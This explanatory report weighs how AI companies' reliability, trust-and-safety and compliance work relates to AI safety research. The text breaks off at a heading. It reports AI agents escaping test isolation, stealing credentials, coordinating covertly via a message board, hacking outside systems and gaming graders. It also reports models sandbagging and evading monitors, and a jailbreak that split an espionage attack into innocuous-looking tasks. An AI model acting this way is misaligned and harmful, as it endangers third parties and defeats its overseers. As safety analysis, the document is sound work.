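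Companies have their own reasons to prevent models from cheating on tasks, but the safety community also worries that a model may learn something broader from cheating on small ones. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* by training a model in the same size class as Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training tasks that they knew a model could cheat on.

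The model learned to cheat on them and also behaved badly elsewhere. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It tampered with its own scoring and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or collect rewards beyond the task. When a test had no obvious grader, or offered no reward for misbehaving, the model seemed well aligned. One of the researchers therefore warned that ordinary alignment tests would hardly reveal the problem.

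The model never made an unauthorised attack before this training, and Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. These comparisons leave some doubt about the cause, because the model received a lot of extra training along with the opportunities to cheat. Another AI model simulated every computer system in the security tests, so no real systems were at risk.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had been trying for several months to keep such tasks out of its training. By spring its engineers were producing new tasks faster than its systems could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and rebuilt the checking process. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use, for problems ranging from opportunities to cheat to tasks that didn't work, and brought them back only after fixing them. Some bad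 tasks still got through, in some cases because a human reviewer had dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm.

These checks are partly a substitute for the community's work, because they remove tasks that a safety researcher would otherwise have to find. They are also a complement, because the 80 tasks in the experiment came from the company's own lists of tasks on which models had cheated or could cheat. Without those lists, the researchers would have had to invent some. University researchers have no access to the lists and benefit only from what the company publishes. Publication can also help competitors. Anthropic, for example, built one of its simulations from OpenAI's public account of the July incident.

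The researchers also found that adding training tasks aimed at good behaviour can substantially reduce cheating. For the cheating that remains, they recommend inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable there, so that it doesn't learn to be dishonest in general. They expect cheating to become harder to remove as models get smarter, so companies will probably keep needing this research however much they spend on checking tasks.

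### When agents exceed their permissions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the problem began in May, when an agent in a training run left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents for a file it lacked. Other agents found the note and left their own, and they came to use the store to share discoveries, including ways to reach the internet.

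A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. Engineers revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had used and rebuilt the store, which also happened to erase the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board by the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

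The repair ended the outage within days, which made it a success by the usual standards of reliability work. But the engineers had repaired the software store and left the agents as they were. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or understand the agents' messages to each other.

OpenAI later investigated why the agents had behaved this way. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to break the rules. Most already had the answer they needed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the grader also checked how they got the answer. OpenAI's version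 of the grader didn't check this.

Customers pay for persistent agents. Rabanser and colleagues measure how well an agent copes with broken tools by dividing its success rate with faults by its success rate without them, so finding a way around a fault raises the score and giving up lowers it. That persistence helps a customer whose booking system has timed out, but OpenAI's agents also broke out of their test environment because they kept looking for ways around obstacles. Work that only makes agents more persistent may therefore have a negative relevance weight. OpenAI now also rewards its models for pointing out that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping.

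OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented the attack, but they were not running in this test. Its own later tests suggest that the instructions and software it normally puts around its products can cut a model's tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. It also believes that its monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. It had built these protections largely for customers and other internal uses. Companies have less commercial reason to protect against a model that no customer uses, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack.

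OpenAI has since tested newer models on the hardest tasks from the same evaluation, with decoy targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the July attack, went after the decoys in 56% of tests without its normal safeguards. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The result is impressive, but OpenAI has drawn on the same incident for its alignment training, and experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a near-perfect score means less when the test resembles the training.

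#### When the model thinks nothing is real

Such tests are also hard to interpret because the model may realise it is being tested. Anthropic faced this problem when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test environment had left them online.

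In July Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In a later assessment, it withdrew that explanation, which had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The researchers reran the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, from various points and varied the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outsider would see its answer.

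In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They would be fairly harmless in use if they did damage only when the environment really was simulated, but dangerous if they could also convince themselves that a real environment was simulated, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

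Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. One kind of monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. A model's account of its own beliefs is much harder to check than a refund policy it has quoted.

### Do more capable models behave better?

If models become better aligned simply because companies make them more capable, ordinary product development does some of the safety community's work. The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes roughly this view. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that alignment is improving as capabilities grow by several measures, including how well models follow their developers' written rules. He also thinks it has kept improving past the point where people could reliably check the work themselves, because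 developers can use AI models to monitor other models.

But he doesn't think the improvement is fast enough. Models still cheat, mislead people and fall for tricks, and their reliability is far below what high-stakes uses require. Meanwhile, companies give them increasingly important work. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but people give it three times as many tasks of the same importance, they will see 50% more misbehaviour. Barak expects progress to take many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea, and he doesn't think researchers can wait for AI systems to do the work for them. The graphs are "fake" in that they sketch his intuitions, so they aren't evidence for his view.

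Some of the evidence supports him. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Anthropic found that successive Claude models have generally become less prone to bending evidence to justify an action. The most capable models that Rabanser and colleagues tested also broke the fewest customer-service rules.

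The trend has exceptions. Mythos 5 was among Anthropic's most capable models and did worse than the others on the behaviours behind its incidents. In his March 2026 essay, Barak called it perhaps the best news in AI safety that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, since this is what allows one model to monitor another. By July, OpenAI's agents were dividing up an attack among themselves and trying to hide their cheating from automatic graders, though OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Barak had listed the oversight of large numbers of agents as unfinished work, so the incident supports his claim that progress is too slow more than it supports his optimism about collusion.

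The results for Astra are the most awkward for an optimist. OpenAI found it better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. It has more control over its written reasoning, which is less likely to contain anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors in other ways. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and emphasises that most of these results come from tests in which researchers asked the model to hide.

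Suppose a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor, but the monitors miss 25% of its misbehaviour instead of 10%. Undetected misbehaviour then rises by a quarter, while every published behaviour score improves. Wentworth worries that fixing visible faults can leave hidden ones behind, and this can happen without anyone acting badly.

OpenAI's results don't show that better alignment training caused the loss of visibility, since a more capable model might be better at controlling its written reasoning anyway. But training can have this effect. Anthropic discovered in 2026 that some of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid because it could teach them to hide what they are really doing. It traced the problem to software configuration mistakes, which ordinary reliability engineers are good at finding.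 So some reliability work protects the monitoring that the safety community relies on.

### What the companies did

The 2026 incidents show how companies respond when an alignment failure embarrasses them. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused all work on its research computers in which its leading models ran code or reached the internet, then let it resume in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

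Another reason was that Astra, which had no part in the attack, seemed likely to reach the highest level of hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risks. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February.

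OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. These measures are demanding, but OpenAI doesn't require them for less capable models.

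Anthropic acted before any of this became public. In early April its security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from model training to safeguards and security. It also stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

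The company made this large effort before it had suffered a public failure, which suggests that companies will protect themselves without help when they can foresee the danger. But the effort missed security tests, especially those that outside partners ran, and the Claude incidents happened in those tests. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest incident Anthropic had disclosed by then went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI announced its own incident.

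Many of the repairs were ordinary computer security, such as blocking outgoing connections and reducing the number of accounts with access to sensitive systems. Safety researchers contributed more to working out why the models had behaved as they did. They read the models' written reasoning, examined their internal activity, set traps and deliberately trained a misaligned model. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That left out the weeks in May and June when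 the agents learned to communicate.

Even a limited review can uncover a missed incident. While collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January. METR's investigation of Anthropic will last at least eight weeks and has much wider access.

Better isolation can replace some alignment research. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had really been offline, so either good isolation or a well-behaved model would have been enough to prevent them. If improved isolation stops 95% of such accidents instead of 50%, an hour spent making models behave well in isolated tests is worth a tenth of what it was. But a customer's agent usually needs the internet and access to real accounts to do its job, so better isolation doesn't reduce the value of work on how models behave there.

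### Verdicts

The table gives a judgment for each part of reliability work. "Firm" means several kinds of evidence agree, and "weak" means the judgment is based mainly on indirect evidence or a single case.

| Reliability work | Effect on the safety community's work | How firm is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training | Substitute for work on how chatbots treat users; much less so for agents | Moderate: controlled experiments, but at one company and mostly on older models |
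| Reducing invented facts | Substitute where someone can check the answer; little help with a model's claims about its own beliefs | Firm on companies' motives, weak on their progress |
| Consistency and following instructions | Mostly a shared label; harmful when it only makes agents more persistent | Moderate on slow progress (15 models, two sets of tasks); weak on the harm, which rests mainly on one incident |
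| Stopping cheating during training | Substitute for finding faulty tasks; complement for researchers who can study those tasks | Moderate: a large experiment, but in simulation |
| Keeping agents within their permissions | Substitute for isolation and routine monitoring; not for finding out whether good test results will hold in real use | Firm that companies now spend heavily on it; weak that newer models behave better outside tests |

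Almost all the numbers behind these judgments come from the companies that built the models, except the reliability measurements, which come from researchers at Princeton University. Both companies published results that embarrassed them, which is some reason to trust the rest. But Anthropic dropped its first explanation of its incidents after looking more closely, and METR's findings could change the last row again.

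## Trust-and-safety teams

Trust-and-safety teams deal with users who abuse a product, not with the product failures that reliability engineers handle. They set a service's rules, look for people who break them and decide what to do about it. Such teams developed at social networks, marketplaces and other platforms that connect strangers, because some of those strangers make threats, commit fraud or share pictures of child abuse. AI developers now have similar teams, and part of their work concerns dangers that worry the AI safety community.

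### How a case moves through a platform

On a video platform, a typical case goes like this:

1. The company writes a policy on what users may not post.
2. A classifier, which is a program that sorts material into categories, checks each new video against the policy. Other users can also report a video.
3. Human moderators look at videos that the classifier can't settle or that users have reported.
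4. The company removes the video, or suspends or bans the account.
5. The user can appeal, and the company looks at the decision again.
6. If the video shows a serious crime, the company may report it to the authorities. American companies send child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police.

Most cases skip the third step. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. The rest could still be more than five million videos.

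Platforms have been cutting trust-and-safety staff. In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. It cut more trust-and-safety jobs in Asia and Europe in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). Employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told the Guardian that layoffs had left "skeleton teams". Accounts of the Guardian's story differ on the size of the cuts. Some groups lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that some kept half or two-thirds.

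Meta says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators on average and find 10% more violations. Its employees say the systems misjudge posts that depend on context, especially in languages other than English. Both could be right, since the average covers millions of posts, most of which are probably easy to judge.

Hardly any of these moderators worked on catastrophic risks, so AI safety is about as neglected without them as it was before. Counting them as AI safety workers would make the field appear to be shrinking.

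### The same function at an AI developer

An AI developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models, such as writing malware or planning a weapon. Classifiers check the user's prompts and the model's outputs, and can block either. The developer also monitors whole accounts over time.

Account monitoring matters more for chatbots than for social networks, because the only person who sees a chatbot conversation may be the one breaking the rules, while a threatening video has viewers who can report it. Anthropic takes reports from users and also runs its own detection systems, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes looking for patterns in how an attacker behaves rather than judging single exchanges.

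The published numbers are hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 11.4 million (Anthropic, 2026) in the first half of 2026. It described the earlier bans as enforcement of its usage policy, but the later description also covers its terms of service and its rules on where people may use Claude, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with dangerous requests. The company reversed about 11% of appealed bans in the later period, up from about 3% a year earlier, which may mean that it is banning more people by mistake.

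Developers also publish threat reports, which describe selected campaigns and how the company stopped them. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. In October 2026 it described a fake research centre in Latin America, run from Russia, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*.

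#### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

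The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked routine on their own. A classifier that judged one request at a time could have allowed them all. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

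Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully automated attacks. Claude's unreliability gave the victims some protection in this case, but engineers will remove that protection when they make the model more reliable.

Anthropic's next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. By then, GTG-1002's methods had spread to every kind of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals.

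### Suspecting the user or the model

A trust-and-safety team treats the user as the possible wrongdoer, while misalignment researchers treat the model as the possible source of harm, even when the user is honest. It is misuse if a criminal persuades an agent to attack a bank, and misalignment if the agent attacks the bank because doing so would help it finish a harmless task. The bank's records might look the same in both cases.

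Banning an account stops a criminal, at least until he opens another, but it doesn't fix a misaligned model, which continues to serve every other customer. Monitoring for malicious users may also miss a model's misbehavior when the user has asked for nothing wrong.

Investigators can rely on an AI model with more confidence when they are investigating its users than when they are investigating the model itself. Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the GTG-1002 data. That was reasonable because the suspects were people, although the same data showed Claude inventing results for the attackers. If the investigators had been asking whether Claude was hiding something, they would have needed another way to check.

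### Filters for weapons and hacking

Classifiers that stop users from getting help with biological weapons or cyberattacks are the trust-and-safety work most likely to replace work by the AI safety community. Safety researchers once had to argue for these safeguards, but companies now build them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. An AI model used the list to generate examples of each, and the researchers trained classifiers on them. They then invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every forbidden question in a field, and offered up to $15,000 for one.

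The testers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype they tested refused many more requests than later versions did. The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the compute the system needs by checking exchanges in two stages. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads signals inside the model as it writes, screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute.

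| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Human attack time | over 3,000 hours, on the prototype | over 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | none | none |
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.38 percentage points more, in the practical version | 0.05% of traffic |
| Extra computing | 23.7%, in the practical version | roughly 1% |

The last figure is an inference. Cunningham and colleagues report that their new design uses less than one-fortieth of the compute of their own baseline, which used about 50% more than the older design. If the older design added 23.7%, the new one adds a little under 1%.

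A result of "none found" depends on who is looking. Skilled attackers outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the 2026 system, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. Both studies come from the company that sells the protected models. Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, which have extra safeguards, between December 2025 and August 2026. The safeguards may have worked, or some abuse may have gone unnoticed.

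In the 2025 study's automated test, the model alone refused 14% of the attacks and the model with classifiers refused over 95%, so the classifiers stopped about 94% of the attacks that the model would have let through. This suggests that, if the two safeguards fail independently, an hour spent teaching the model itself to refuse such attacks is worth about a seventeenth as much as it would be without the classifiers. An hour spent on the attacks that still get through is worth as much as before.

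Not all of this counts as outside work. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, worked on both studies, and Anthropic did the 2025 research to meet its own commitments on dangerous capabilities. Without members of the safety community at the company, the classifiers might have come later or been weaker.

Commercial motives are easier to see in the improvements between the two versions. False refusals annoy paying customers and computing costs the company money, so its engineers had reason to reduce both, whatever they thought about pandemics. Few customers ask for filters that better resist attackers who want a weapon. A community researcher who makes these filters cheaper to run is therefore more likely to duplicate the company's work than one who looks for ways past them.

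#### Attackers can choose their model

A strong filter at one company gives little protection if an attacker can use another company's model instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation. A developer that lets anyone download its model also can't monitor people who run it on their own computers.

Attackers can switch among models that are about equally capable, so protection follows the weakest-link rule of Hirshleifer's island, where the sea comes in over the lowest dike. More work on the best filter adds little. Bringing the least protected developer up to standard is worth more once the others have good filters, because attackers then have fewer alternatives. Other companies' filters are therefore complements to that work.

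### Records that misalignment researchers need

Trust-and-safety teams collect evidence about how people and models behave outside the laboratory. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related abuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to improve its classifiers and probes. The GTG-1002 records contain long stretches of work by an agent that kept overstating its results to the people directing it. Researchers who study whether models report their own work honestly would struggle to stage anything as realistic.

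Suppose researchers can prevent a kind of harm only if the company has kept a usable record of an early case and they then work out what went wrong. If better monitoring raises the chance of a usable record from 20% to 80%, an hour that improves their diagnosis is worth four times as much, so this kind of outside work complements their research.

The monitoring software may also be useful. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could adapt their classifiers to misalignment by rewriting the list of forbidden content. The company would already have paid for the system that screens conversations quickly and cheaply. The difficult part would be finding realistic examples of a model pursuing its own aims, which are much rarer than examples of people asking for forbidden things.

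Most of these benefits go to researchers inside the company. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic shares intelligence about abuse with authorities and industry partners, and publishes case studies with snippets of code and prompts. Anthropic says these cases aren't typical, so outsiders can't use them to estimate how often abuse happens. After the September 2026 publication, one critic on X complained that the company makes claims nobody can verify, according to The National (2026). The complaint is fair with respect to outsiders, who see only what the company selects.

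Privacy is a good reason not to give outsiders customers' conversations, but a company could let vetted researchers run searches on its own computers and take away only the results. METR's reviews of the 2026 incidents show that companies can give outsiders access, though those reviews covered the companies' own agents rather than customers' accounts.

Better records make no difference to a researcher who has no chance of seeing them, but they make it more valuable to negotiate access for outsiders.

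### Spam, harassment, impersonation and sexual images

Much trust-and-safety work deals with spam, harassment, impersonation and sexual images. The harm to victims can be severe, and companies should do this work. But the work has almost no effect on whether an AI system escapes human control or helps someone start a pandemic, so its relevance weight for the safety community's problem is close to zero.

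Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make or alter child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban followed an outcry over Grok, the chatbot on X, which had briefly let users make sexualised pictures of real people.

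The ban covers apps sold for "undressing" people. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that it also applies to providers whose systems foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material. Providers need adequate technical safeguards before they can put such a system on the EU market, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

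To comply, a developer might block requests to undress a real person, train a classifier to recognise sexual images, and compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Anthropic already makes such comparisons, which accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 reports it sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. None of these measures helps show whether a model has concealed aims.

Enforcement has started slowly. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable that day, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national bodies responsible for the AI Act, according to UA.News'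 *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. If enforcement improves, regulators and companies will probably spend much more on work that they call AI safety, but the value of an hour of misalignment research will stay about the same.

The law could have a small side effect. A developer with no way to screen its model's output would have to build one, and could later use the same software to look for weapons instructions, though the ban wouldn't require it to.

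### When misuse is the catastrophe

Some abuse work, such as preventing engineered pandemics, has much more than a name in common with AI safety. A catastrophe that a terrorist causes with a model's help is no better than one the model causes by itself. Filters against biological weapons can replace the community's work on misuse only because both address the same problem.

The evidence that such misuse could become catastrophic is mixed. Anthropic says it has blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, but outsiders can't judge how close anyone came. The hacking cases are better documented. Financially motivated criminals, a state espionage operator and an activist with stolen access keys each kept up attacks on several victims at once, work that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. These were serious crimes, but none came close to a catastrophe.

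The objection applies to particular tasks rather than whole departments. Suppose a developer employs 500 trust-and-safety staff, of whom 25 work on safeguards against biological weapons and major cyberattacks. If each of the 25 does half as much to prevent a catastrophe as a community researcher on the same problem, and the other staff do nothing to prevent one, the department is equivalent to 12.5 community researchers. With 50 community members working on misuse and logarithmic returns, the department's work lowers the value of their next hour by 20%. Counting each of the 500 staff as a community researcher would give a fall of 91%.

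Companies also can't see all the misuse that matters. Anthropic could see only what the group GTG-1002 did with Claude. Someone working on a pathogen could ask one company's model some questions and another's the rest, and neither company would see the whole project. Each company can improve its own filters without closing that gap, so the community's hours will probably keep more of their value if spent on the gap than on another filter for one company's product.

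## Regulatory compliance

Developers build some safeguards for their own reasons, but since 2025 the largest have also had legal duties to assess catastrophic risks. Their compliance teams produce documents, tests and procedures to meet those duties. Lawmakers wrote many of the rules with the safety community's worries in mind, and some duties lead developers to do work the community would otherwise do. Other duties make the community's work more useful or have nothing to do with it.

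### What the rules require

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models, face four main sets of rules. In the European Union, the AI Act is binding, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out a voluntary way for these companies to show that they meet their safety duties under it. The other three are the state laws SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

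*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state laws follow one template. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and place their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. In California and Illinois, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York sets the number at 100 people. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

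A compliance team has to produce some or all of the following:

- a risk framework, which explains how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous and what it will do about it
- model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and tends to do
- incident reports
- material for outside auditors
- documentation about each model

| | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
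| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for the first incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Company describes its use of third parties | Company describes its use of third parties | Annual independent audit |
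| Sanctions include | Recall of a model | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). But the accord is voluntary, so if a signatory skips its audit, no attorney general can sue, and outsiders who want the audit have to press for it themselves. The accord therefore replaces less of their work than a law with the same wording would.

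### Risk frameworks

Under the EU code, a company's framework must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would need and estimate when a future model will reach the next tier. The company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin.

California requires less. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the law, lists ten subjects that a large developer's published framework must cover, such as its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty.

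SB 53's requirement that large developers publish frameworks is a substitute for the work of volunteers who used to press companies for them. By the time the bill passed, the legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not always with enough detail. The attorney general now enforces the requirement, so someone who spends a day asking a large developer to publish a framework is duplicating that work.

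Work on the contents of a framework has become more valuable, however. Neither text fixes the level at which a capability becomes dangerous, so each company chooses its own. If a researcher shows where a threshold should be and a company adopts it, the company is legally bound by it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written for an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the EU code. METR put an earlier version into the public domain, so any compliance team can copy that version. A template like this used to help only companies that wanted a framework, but now it also helps those that must have one. A second template of the same quality would add much less.

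California's SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law wouldn't stop a company from weakening a commitment, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause training. Outsiders still have to read the reasons and object to bad ones. The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

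### Tests for loss of control

The EU code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must test for loss of control with methods that are at least "state of the art", and must reduce the risk that the model deceives them during testing, for example by doing badly on purpose.

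Nobody has a reliable test of this kind. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-6 Astra could, when told to, do badly on purpose without getting caught. The code measures a company against the best existing methods, so a company can comply by using a poor method if nobody has a better one. If someone publishes a better method, the legal minimum should rise, though a company could argue for some time about whether the new method counts as the state of the art.

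The rule makes a good test for concealed aims more valuable, because companies previously had little commercial reason to pay for one. Suppose a researcher invents a reliable test that two of the ten leading developers would have adopted without the rule, and nine adopt with it. If the test does equal good at each company, the rule makes the hours she spent on it do four and a half times as much good, so it complements her work.

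Usable tests already exist for hacking and biological weapons, and compliance teams will run them without help. A volunteer who repeats those tests on the same model will mostly learn what the company already knows. Her result is worth having if there is reason to doubt the company's.

The code also requires independent outside evaluators with expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and good security. A company may do without them if the model is similar to or safer than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. A public call that stays open for 20 business days can count as a search. If the search fails, the company only has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The duty is therefore weak for any risk that few people know how to test, so training a new team of evaluators also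 makes it harder for companies to claim that nobody qualified is available.

The code suggests giving evaluators who qualify at least 20 business days for most evaluations and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activity and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. Outside researchers would otherwise have to negotiate these conditions with each company separately.

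#### When a form is enough

The same regulatory duty can complement the AI safety community's work or only share a label with it, depending on what the regulator accepts as proof of compliance. An example is a duty to report on the risk that AI agents used throughout a company's own research escape its control.

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A company could write that its staff had reviewed its agents, seen no sign of concealed aims and judged the risk to be low. The law doesn't specify how thorough the review must be.

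A signatory to the EU code that reached the same conclusion would have to support it in its report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The report must include all the relevant test results, how the company ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The company must also explain why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

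The European report requires a test whose results hold up to expert review, but the company can write the Californian summary without any test. A good test would cost money and might find problems. If two of ten developers would have adopted the researcher's test anyway, a rule that accepts the summary leaves the number at two and doesn't change the value of her work.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can't deny a problem it knows about. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects a company that didn't look very hard for problems. The samples in the European report only make it longer unless somebody reads them. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code asked for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit, in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*,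 an online edition of the code.

### Incident reports

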